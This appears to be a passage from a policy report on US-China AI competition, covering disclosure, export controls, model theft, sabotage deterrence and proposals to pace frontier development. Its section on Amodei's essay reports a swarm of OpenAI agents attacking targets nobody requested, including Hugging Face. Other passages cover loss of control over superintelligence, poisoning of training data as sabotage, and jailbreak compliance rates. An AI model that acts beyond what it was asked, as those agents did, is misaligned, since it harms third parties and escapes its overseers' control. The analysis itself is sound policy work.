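Earlier in the year, METR's report on internal agents had far fewer important cuts. The subject probably explains more of the difference, though the four developers may also have been more open then. Competitors can use evidence about what speeds up research, whereas the risk in disclosing an agent's misbehavior is embarrassment.

Anthropic's public statements also gave a slightly different impression from its private ones. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference is small, but a company that wants to reassure the public has a reason to err in this direction.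 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Revealing progress without revealing methods

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand," but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The loss curve contains no training methods, but rivals can see from it that large gains in pretraining were available in 2026, and some of them might respond by putting more of their computing into pretraining. Something similar may have happened with reasoning models, when DeepSeek released R1 within months of OpenAI showing that the approach worked.

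In the example with the fourfold advantage, total spending is 70 when the weaker developer wrongly thinks it is level with the leader. If the leader reveals only its lead, the total falls to 51.2. If the disclosure also lets the follower catch up completely, the total rises to 80, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 80% to 50%. A leader therefore has a selfish reason to redact its methods, and in this example the redactions also keep spending down. A commitment to share every future result would be different, because it would reduce the stake itself.

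Anthropic has already shown that a developer can disclose how capable its model is while withholding information that would help rivals copy it. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the capabilities of what was then Anthropic's best model, but Anthropic gave access only to a limited set of partners working on cyber defense. Rivals learned how good the model was but couldn't buy access and distill it. Anthropic's stated reason for restricting access was the model's large jump in capabilities, not the threat of copying. Anthropic also attributed the gains it could identify to its human researchers but withheld the details as "research-sensitive," in a passage quoted by *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. It told outside reviewers more.

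*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests using outside evaluators regularly, for example by having METR track progress inside each firm. An evaluator can examine secret evidence and publish only its conclusion. This works as long as rivals trust the evaluator. A Chinese company may find that harder if the evaluator is an American nonprofit that lets the American company remove most of the evidence.

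Even an accurate and trusted disclosure might not calm the side that is behind. In his 1961 speech, Gilpatric let Khrushchev know that the Americans knew how few missiles he had. A year later, Khrushchev was secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for that weakness.

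## Does rivalry between the United States and China justify larger training runs?

American officials and AI executives often point to China when they argue for building AI faster. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. In July 2025, the White House called winning the race "imperative" in its AI Action Plan. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes both statements to dispute them.

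The case for scaling rests on four premises:

1. A lead in AI gives a country military and political power.
2. More computing produces the lead.
3. The leader can keep it.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) states all four in detail. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 and thinks a government could field a new military capability, such as coordinating a swarm of drones, within weeks of having a model that can do it. It calls computing power the most important ingredient, because developers with more chips can run more experiments, find better algorithms and have their models help build the next ones. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, closing Chinese companies' access to overseas data centers and preventing distillation.

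For the fourth premise, Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove this limit. It also considers Chinese developers less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These results are fairly good evidence about misuse, but they don't show which country would be better at controlling a much more capable system. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it would benefit commercially from the restrictions it recommends.

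None of Anthropic's recommendations is to train larger models. It wants the government to hold China back and to promote American AI abroad.

### Whether China is in the same race

The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project heard a different view in April 2026 from Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) said that American companies are racing to build the most capable systems regardless of cost, while China is seeking wide adoption. Chinese companies give away models that are good enough for many purposes, which undercuts American sales and reduces the influence that the United States would have as the world's supplier. Lohn warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the most capable systems.

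Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee the same month that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI throughout manufacturing, healthcare, research and government, not to build AGI. Both Chan and the Brookings paper *China is running multiple AI races* describe competitions to make models efficient, get people to use them and put AI into physical products such as robots.

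The spending figures support this view. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, a yearly average of less than 3% of the $650 billion that the four main American hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 alone. China's government is spending heavily on other things. Robotics is a major target of its new $138 billion venture capital fund, and the program that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project aims to make chips without foreign suppliers. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, up from 10% or less before 2023, when Nvidia held the rest of the market.

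China's priorities may partly reflect a shortage of chips, which gives it good reason to value efficiency. Chan thinks both scarcity and policy matter, and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia on American chips they can't legally import. But American Affairs warns against dismissing China's emphasis on open models and applications as settling for less.

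The best evidence that China's government has deliberately chosen not to race to scale is that it passed up American AI chips. Washington relaxed its controls on some of these chips in late 2025, but the American commerce secretary told the Senate the following April that China hadn't bought any. A government determined to train the largest possible model would probably have bought them. But China's government might have refused imports to protect its own chipmakers and still hope to build AGI on Chinese chips later. It therefore doesn't seem to be racing to scale now, but this is weak evidence of what it would do with plenty of chips.

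Chinese developers are also competing fiercely with each other. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes price wars that have destroyed profits across the industry. ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99% in May 2024, and its main rivals followed within days. Companies poach each other's researchers, and more than thirty provincial governments finance local champions. Anhui province's AI plan gives competition with other regions, not national security, as the reason for its investments.

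If domestic rivalry drives much of Chinese companies' spending, an American slowdown wouldn't stop that spending, and an American acceleration would increase it less than a race between two countries would suggest. Price wars in China also leave these companies with less money for computing.

### Turning a better model into power

A country can lead on benchmarks without leading in cyber defense, robotics or weapons production. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that the important gaps are specific ones that change what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if its systems could attack American weapons without American systems detecting the attacks. A one-place lead on a general leaderboard might change very little. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, which a better model doesn't provide.

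The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain more power from spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies than from inventing it. He and Allan Dafoe applied this idea to armies in a 2023 paper on electricity and AI. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize it, the history of such technologies makes it unlikely that a country can quickly turn AI advances into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* also concludes that if AI improves gradually, a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier.

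Anthropic and Ding disagree largely about how long adoption takes. The lead in actual use is

lead in models + China's adoption time − America's adoption time

Suppose the United States is 7 months ahead in models but takes 18 months to put a new capability to use, while China takes 10 (both adoption times are invented). China would then start using the capability a month before the United States. With a 24-month lead in models, the United States would start 16 months before China. If both countries needed only a few weeks, as Anthropic expects for military uses, the United States would keep almost all of its 7-month lead. Anthropic accepts part of Ding's point, since it lists domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts of the competition and says China could win on them with slightly weaker models.

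Adoption is probably fastest in hacking, because an attacker needs only a model and computers. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese company had built Claude Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure. Defense takes longer because, as Lohn explains, AI can write a fix for a flaw, but the owners of some systems can't easily restart them to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the fix to work out what the flaw was. An American lead in finding flaws could therefore give China new ways to attack anyone who updates slowly.

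AI that automates research might also break Ding's pattern. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, with 10,000 copies running at once. They suggest that even if this made progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year. A 7-month head start would then equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by late 2026 suggests that some acceleration has begun, though far less than tenfold.

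But faster research wouldn't remove every delay. A new drone design still needs a factory, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI will soon speed up production enough, because progress in robotics has been slow. They also question whether any single advance would let a country dominate others. If each step is modest, the leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate, rather than one. And if progress became explosive, the leader would be more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would have the advantage.

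The first premise is therefore fairly convincing for hacking, where a lead of a few months could matter a lot. It is much less certain for military power in general, unless automated research produces a much bigger lead than today's.

### How much of the lead comes from computing

Estimates of the American advantage in computing power are fairly close. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts it at 9 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from 10 to 1, and Anthropic cites a study that projects about 11 to 1 if the government tightens its restrictions. One analysis of company plans predicts that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

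The American advantage in compute produces a smaller advantage in research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. On these figures, research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, as Gan assumed in his race model.

Since 2023, the calendar lag between American and Chinese developers has fluctuated around an average of seven months. It would have grown by almost six months a year if American developers had advanced 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones. The American advantage may have been smaller in earlier years, or Chinese developers may have gained about as much from copying, efficient engineering and foreign data centers as American developers gained from their extra chips. Anthropic favors the second explanation and blames distillation and evasion of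 export controls, though it also credits Chinese talent. Chan gives more weight to original research. He thinks distillation can improve a model only so much, and cites new designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that reduce the computing their models need.

In either case, the second premise doesn't directly justify larger training runs. Anthropic argues that computing power makes experiments possible, and that these lead to better algorithms. The modest size of most of its 2026 training runs fits that argument well. But if the largest training runs turn out to produce the best hacking models, the size of a run would matter more to national security.

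### Espionage or attack

The most serious objection to the third premise, that the leader can keep its lead, comes from *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman. They don't dispute the reasons for racing. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence arrived suddenly and could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent.

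On those assumptions, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence. They could keep pace if espionage worked, but if it failed, they would have a motive to attack the project before it finished, perhaps with a limited strike that they hoped wouldn't lead to nuclear war. Tighter security therefore makes an attack more likely, and concentrating the work at a few secure sites makes one easier to carry out.

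Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons rivals might not attack a US project to build superintelligence. Rivals might not understand how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but its size, energy use and supply chains would make that very difficult. Or rivals might prefer competing to attacking because they believe they can still win, but that requires a close race, in which no country has the large lead that is supposed to give the winner time for safety.

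Those who favor racing can reply that espionage may only partly succeed. A rival that steals a model a few months late, or steals the weights without the methods, hasn't kept pace but may not feel desperate enough to start a war. The threat of American retaliation would also make an attack very dangerous. This reply has some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. But saboteurs did damage Iran's nuclear program with the Stuxnet computer worm, so covert attacks seem more plausible than missile strikes.

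Another possible reply is that AI will bring a continuing advantage rather than total victory. Anthropic rejects the idea that one side will at some point have won for good. If no victory is final, rivals have less reason to attack, but being first is also worth less. The danger that Katzke and Futerman describe grows with the value of winning, so anyone who claims that the winner will dominate the world also has to explain why the loser wouldn't attack before that happened.

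A bigger lead could make this problem worse. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work while it still could. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for ignoring this "security dilemma," in which measures that one country considers defensive look aggressive to another. Anthropic hopes that a large lead would make China more willing to discuss safety. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a competitor that is far behind is harder to persuade to pause.

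### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will disable the project, because they would be in danger whether the state kept control of its AI or lost it. Every state can foresee this, so none tries.

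Rivals could start by spying on a project, then corrupt its training data or quietly degrade a training run. If that failed, they could openly hack the power plants or cooling systems that a data center depends on, and finally bomb the data center itself. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state couldn't prevent all this. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They therefore think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the superpowers. To keep it stable, they recommend telling rivals clearly which actions would bring which response, placing data centers far from cities, and letting other states see into them.

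To estimate how much sabotage might reduce spending, suppose in the contest model that with probability m, the loser disables the winner's AI model and both end up with nothing. With V = 100, L = 60 and k = 10, total spending falls from 72.4 to 32.4 when m = 0.5, and neither developer spends anything when m = 0.9. Sabotage discourages spending more than theft does, because theft leaves both sides with a useful model. This calculation leaves out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

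Deterrence works only if a state notices a dangerous project in time. A state can see a large data center from space, but not the progress inside it. Anthropic held models for months without showing them to the public, and better algorithms could produce a breakthrough without any new construction. An automated research program would need many chips, but from outside they would look much like chips serving customers. A state that can't tell the difference might attack too late, or attack a harmless site.

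Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise further problems with deterrence. Sabotage can destroy a cluster of chips but not the knowledge of how to train a model, so it delays progress without ending it. As training becomes more efficient, developers will eventually be able to match today's frontier without large data centers. If cyber defenses improve faster than cyberattacks, missiles may be the only threat left, and a mistake about what a data center contains could then lead to nuclear war. Deterrence also works only if every important government believes the threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race might carry a higher risk of nuclear war.

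Supporters of MAIM can answer some of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on spies as well as satellites, and openness about data centers might prevent some mistakes. A delay could also be worthwhile if people used it to make AI safer. These answers are reasonable if governments want to reassure each other, but less convincing if a government thinks it could win by hiding its best work.

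The threat of sabotage would probably affect where developers train models more than how much they spend. A single large training site is the easiest target, so a developer that feared sabotage would have reason to spread its chips over many places and rely on better algorithms, rather than build the largest possible training run in one location. Spreading out the chips might also make a dangerous project harder to find.

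### Comparing the dangers

The fourth premise compares a Chinese lead with the risks of speed. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which this comparison favors racing. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence they built. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control. A government concerned with its own survival would then build it.

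The decision reverses if an agreement could cut the chance of China going ahead to below 10%, or if haste raised the risk of losing control above 20%. The example also assumes that American success would end the danger from China, but China might build its own system later, and the American government could then face both risks.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider even a 10% risk far too high. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race will accept a double-digit risk because losing seems intolerable.

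Katzke and Futerman add that a victory could endanger the democracy it was meant to protect. Whoever controlled a system powerful enough to defeat China would also be more powerful than anyone else in the United States, and a secret crash program would leave little time for Congress or the public to constrain them. Aschenbrenner relied on America's constitutional checks and balances to address this danger. Those checks are a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to hurry, since they depend on people having time to use them.

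Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use four payoff tables to show how the decision to race changes as one accepts more of their argument. They start with the view of those who favor racing. Next they count the dangers of a race, including nuclear instability, which lowers the payoff when both sides race. They then lower the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not dominate anyone. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to reflect the benefits of cooperation. The table below shows a country's payoffs in each case, alongside those from *The Manhattan Trap*. The last column, calculated from the payoffs, shows how sure a country must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice.

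| Version | Both hold back | Races alone | Both race | Holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favor racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Always better to race |
| Dangers of a race added | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Always better to race |
| Winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Benefits of cooperation added | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| *The Manhattan Trap* | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

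The first two versions are prisoner's dilemmas. In the third, a country gains nothing by racing if it is certain its rival will hold back, but it does better to race if it has any doubt. Only the last change makes restraint reasonable under uncertainty. Someone who accepts everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about the dangers could therefore still favor racing if they doubt that China would cooperate.

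Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers. The order is enough to identify which game the countries are playing, but how much trust they need depends on the numbers, which nobody has measured.

Those who favor racing doubt that governments could establish even that much trust. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a race for dominance, but they also think a voluntary halt would fail, because armies want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check whether a rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman were more optimistic in 2024, because they expected a superintelligence project to need enormous data centers that a rival could easily recognize. They acknowledged that more efficient algorithms might change this, and the small training runs behind most of Anthropic's recent models suggest that this is already starting to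 change.

Recent politics gives little reason for confidence either. Amodei (2026) proposed slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Leavy (2026) objected on behalf of the American side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Beijing was hostile too. But Amodei had combined his proposal with a call for tighter chip controls, so Beijing's reaction isn't a good test of whether China would accept a more balanced offer.

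Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that if the United States tries to win a race to AGI, it could start one by convincing China that it must compete. In July 2025, they thought that no such race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries and many of the best models were open. Some of this evidence has since weakened. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private, although Moonshot has continued to publish its weights. The evidence of China's other priorities still suggests that its government can choose whether to race, and that American policy could influence that choice.

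### Keeping a lead, spending more and training larger models

People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what to do, because the premises might support keeping a lead, spending more on AI or training larger models sooner. The case for keeping a lead is the easiest to make, because it requires only that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, for example in hacking, and that the United States can protect what it has. Better security and limits on what China can obtain would help, without requiring larger training runs. Parrack calls the American lead illusory as long as other states can steal models and algorithmic secrets. By Parrack's figures, a leading American lab could cut its research computing by about 70% and still match its Chinese counterpart's pace, provided the Chinese lab gained nothing from copying.

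Spending more in total makes sense if power depends on how widely a country uses AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's economic strength to depend both on how good its models are and on how many chips it has to run them. Ding's argument also favors broad use. More chips, power plants and skilled workers would help spread AI use even if models improved more slowly. Parrack calculates that if China devoted half of its computing to research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing left as China for running AI. However, American companies don't share their research. If five of them each matched China's research computing separately, the ratio would fall to 13.

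Public funding needs further justification because American companies already spend far more than Chinese ones. Lohn recommends that Congress require developers to prove they can protect their technology before it gives them financial support or regulatory relief. Otherwise, American taxpayers could pay for China's progress. Brookings warns that the data center boom could draw the whole economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI" and take resources from other kinds of AI development.

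Training larger models sooner is the hardest step to justify by rivalry with China. The larger run would have to produce an important ability that the same compute couldn't produce if used for experiments or wider deployment. The United States would also have to use that ability before China copied it, and the gain would have to outweigh the added risk of an accident or an attack. A model that could find and help fix serious flaws in American infrastructure might meet these conditions, if its developer kept it secure and defenders could install the fixes in time. A slightly better general model that a Chinese company could match within a few months probably wouldn't meet them.

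Automated research could change this judgment, because a small head start might then grow into a large one before a rival could catch up. Training a larger model a few months earlier could then be very valuable. But rivals would also have the most reason to attack in this case, and developers would have the least time to notice that they were losing control.

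## What security, export controls and an agreed slowdown do to the incentives

Governments can change what each side gains from a race by making models harder to steal or by keeping chips from a rival. Suppose in the contest model that the leader has better access to chips and so gets four times as much from each dollar as the follower. If the leader wins, the follower has a 50% chance of stealing its model, but the leader can't steal from the follower. One side always wins. As before, winning is worth 100, losing is worth −60, and each side gets 40 if the follower steals the model.

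| Policy | Total spending | Leader's expected return | Follower's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 28.6 | −6.6 |
| Security that stops all theft | 51.2 | 42.4 | −53.6 |
| Chip controls that raise the leader's advantage to ninefold | 18.9 | 48.6 | −9.2 |
| Both | 28.8 | 69.6 | −58.4 |

In the model, better security against theft makes winning more valuable to the leader and leaves the follower with less if it loses, so both spend more. Chip controls make the race more one-sided, so an extra dollar does less to change the outcome and both spend less. With both policies, total spending is lower than with neither. However, the model treats the leader as a single player, so it leaves out what American companies spend to beat each other. It also leaves out attacks, which become more tempting as the follower's expected loss grows.

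### Early and late security

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with the view that security encourages racing. He expects American developers to get very strong security eventually, so he cares mainly about when they get it.

In his scenario, a company with weak security builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research, perhaps tenfold. Its reasons are commercial, and the risk of theft doesn't deter it. China steals the model immediately. The American government then secures the company so that China can't steal later models. But China's own research is now much faster, and the United States races to build AI far smarter than people to stay ahead. If strong security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and it could have delayed the most dangerous systems for longer.

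Greenblatt's post *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* suggests how long the period of weak security might last. He expects developers to be at RAND's security level 3 or below when they build AI that speeds up research labor tenfold, and at level 4 or below when their models outperform top human experts. He thinks spies will probably steal both kinds of model. He expects security to be good enough only for later, much more capable systems.

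The contest supports part of each view. Developers who expect their next model to be stolen spend less on it, but an unexpected theft narrows the gap between rivals and makes them spend more. Greenblatt's scenario depends on developers continuing to spend despite the risk of theft, as they have so far.

A critic could reply that strong security may never arrive, because protecting a model from a determined state would be extraordinarily hard, especially if the model is online or thousands of people need access to it. Developers would then have less reason to race, since others could steal what they built. They might also have to stop work to install better security, which would be a kind of slowdown. Greenblatt doubts that they would stop for long if progress were fast, and thinks a pause would be more useful later, when more capable AI could help them during it.

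Weak security restrains a race only while everyone expects it to stay weak. A government would probably secure its developers after the first serious theft, so it would do better to secure them beforehand. The United States might still use a protected lead to race further ahead instead of slowing down, but without that lead it would have less freedom to choose between the two.

### Export controls

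If Greenblatt is right that spies will steal the important early models, the United States and China will have roughly the same AI, and the side with more chips could run it more widely and improve it faster. Greenblatt therefore thinks export controls must cover chips that are good at running models as well as chips suited to large training runs.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes a similar argument without assuming any theft. Even when Chinese models are close to American ones, a shortage of computing power limits how widely China can deploy them, how many approaches its developers can try, and how much AI it can sell abroad. Export controls thus reduce a follower's return even on models it has already built. They also protect the leader's revenue, because the follower lacks the computing power to serve many of the leader's customers.

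Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting American chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, an American rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to rented American chips abroad.

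Longer gaps between releases would increase the calendar lag even if each new model were no further behind the frontier at release. If a developer's models are always four months behind on release day and it releases one every six months, its best model is seven months behind on average, because it falls further behind until the next one comes out. With a release every 12 months, the average is ten. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. That would be a setback, but the gap was 14 months at its widest since 2023.

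American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews four bills before Congress that are meant to close gaps in the export controls: the MATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. Amodei supports all of them except the Remote Access Security Act in his latest essay on pacing, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

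Critics of the controls argue that scarcity leads Chinese developers to use computing more efficiently. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, yet Chinese models stayed fairly close to American ones. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts thought efficiency also helped explain the small gap.

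Chip scarcity probably encourages efficiency, but this is a weak argument against export controls. A Chinese company with plenty of chips could still use efficient methods. When Chinese developers publish those methods, American developers can also apply them, and on far more hardware. The controls would backfire only if scarcity led to discoveries that Chinese companies would not have made with plenty of chips, and those discoveries were worth more than the missing chips.

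Chinese chipmaking is a more serious risk to the controls. If Chinese companies can't buy Nvidia's chips, they have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei revenue and experience. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that if there is no clear path to superintelligence, strict controls may fail while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The disagreement is largely about how long the race will last. China probably can't build enough chips to matter if the next two or three years decide the race, but if it lasts 15 years, the controls could help create the competitor that eventually makes them useless. Recent progress in AI favors the shorter timetable, although China's refusal to buy the American chips on offer in early 2026 suggests that it will support its own chipmakers in either case.

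Lawfare disputes the idea that the United States can stay ahead by keeping its best AI from rivals. Controls on models look weak, since followers have repeatedly matched the leading models within months. Chips are harder to copy, so that record is less relevant to chip controls.

### Measures against distillation

After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft." White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable without being detected.

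In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes a narrower approach, in which the United States would use existing laws to sanction companies for industrial-scale fraud, such as secretly extracting a model's abilities through large networks of accounts, but leave distillation itself legal. A ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. It would also hurt smaller American developers that learn from other companies' models, while protecting two or three of the largest.

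The threat of sanctions could make distillation riskier for followers and give those that want foreign customers or investors more to lose. If followers distill less, the leader's new models keep their advantage for longer, so training them is more worthwhile. Measures against distillation therefore work like a mild form of security, and they also tend to raise the stakes of the race.

One objection is that sanctions would achieve little. Fedasiuk himself expects that ending distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with its own work on agent swarms. Sanctions also can't recall weights already published, and resellers make it hard to prove who bought the answers. A company with few American customers may care little about sanctions, especially if its government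 supports it.

Others object that sanctions would hurt Americans who use Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Fedasiuk's distinction between fraud and distillation doesn't fully answer this objection, because sanctions on a developer could make its customers nervous about using any of its models. Still, the distinction seems sensible, because a government can investigate fake accounts and payments but can't inspect every training set.

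### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei asks developers to slow down deliberately. Companies would not halt training, but they would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His first reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. His second is his alarm at a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

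The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

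Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, because current models are advanced enough for researchers to learn how alignment fails.

Amodei (2026) is more specific about legislation in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls for risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiates with China.

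The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the delays that the waiting period and Anthropic's two voluntary measures would cause.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
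|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait, required by law | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days' wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The figures are very uncertain. The first row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of postponing the pretraining run. Even so, delaying a single large run does little if research continues in the meantime, as expected when most compute goes to experiments. A limit on how developers use new models in research would slow progress more.

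The waiting period applies to research, so a developer could still sell the new model. But a Chinese company that bought access through a reseller could use the model for research before the American developer was allowed to. To prevent this, the developer would have to delay the release too, and lose revenue in a market where a typical frontier model loses half its share within 12 weeks.

A company that waits alone also risks falling behind its American rivals. Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that the industry would first have to agree on what to limit, such as capabilities or the share of computing used for research. It would then need a way to check compliance and a government willing to support the agreement. In September 2026, President Trump was not interested, and some people thought he could use antitrust law to stop companies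 from coordinating. Leicht warns that if one major developer refused to join, the danger would remain almost as great.

### The objection that pacing helps China

Leavy argues that the AI race can be won either by publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Amodei's plan would hinder both. The plan requires somebody to remain in charge of a model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once the weights are public. China already leads in open-weight models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months.

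Leavy is right that requiring every frontier model to be recallable would leave the market for openly released models to foreign developers. But the rule would matter much less to American companies that already keep their weights private. Whether slowing their research would give China the lead depends on how far the slowdown would set them back and how quickly Chinese developers could catch up.

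Parrack thinks a slowdown may lose almost no time. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after safety problems had already set OpenAI back weeks to months. A steadier pace might avoid such interruptions and be just as fast overall. This is plausible for small delays, but one company's bad year is weak evidence, and the argument can't apply to a slowdown of several years.

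Lifland criticizes Amodei from the other direction. He thinks developers need many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI, far longer than the American lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

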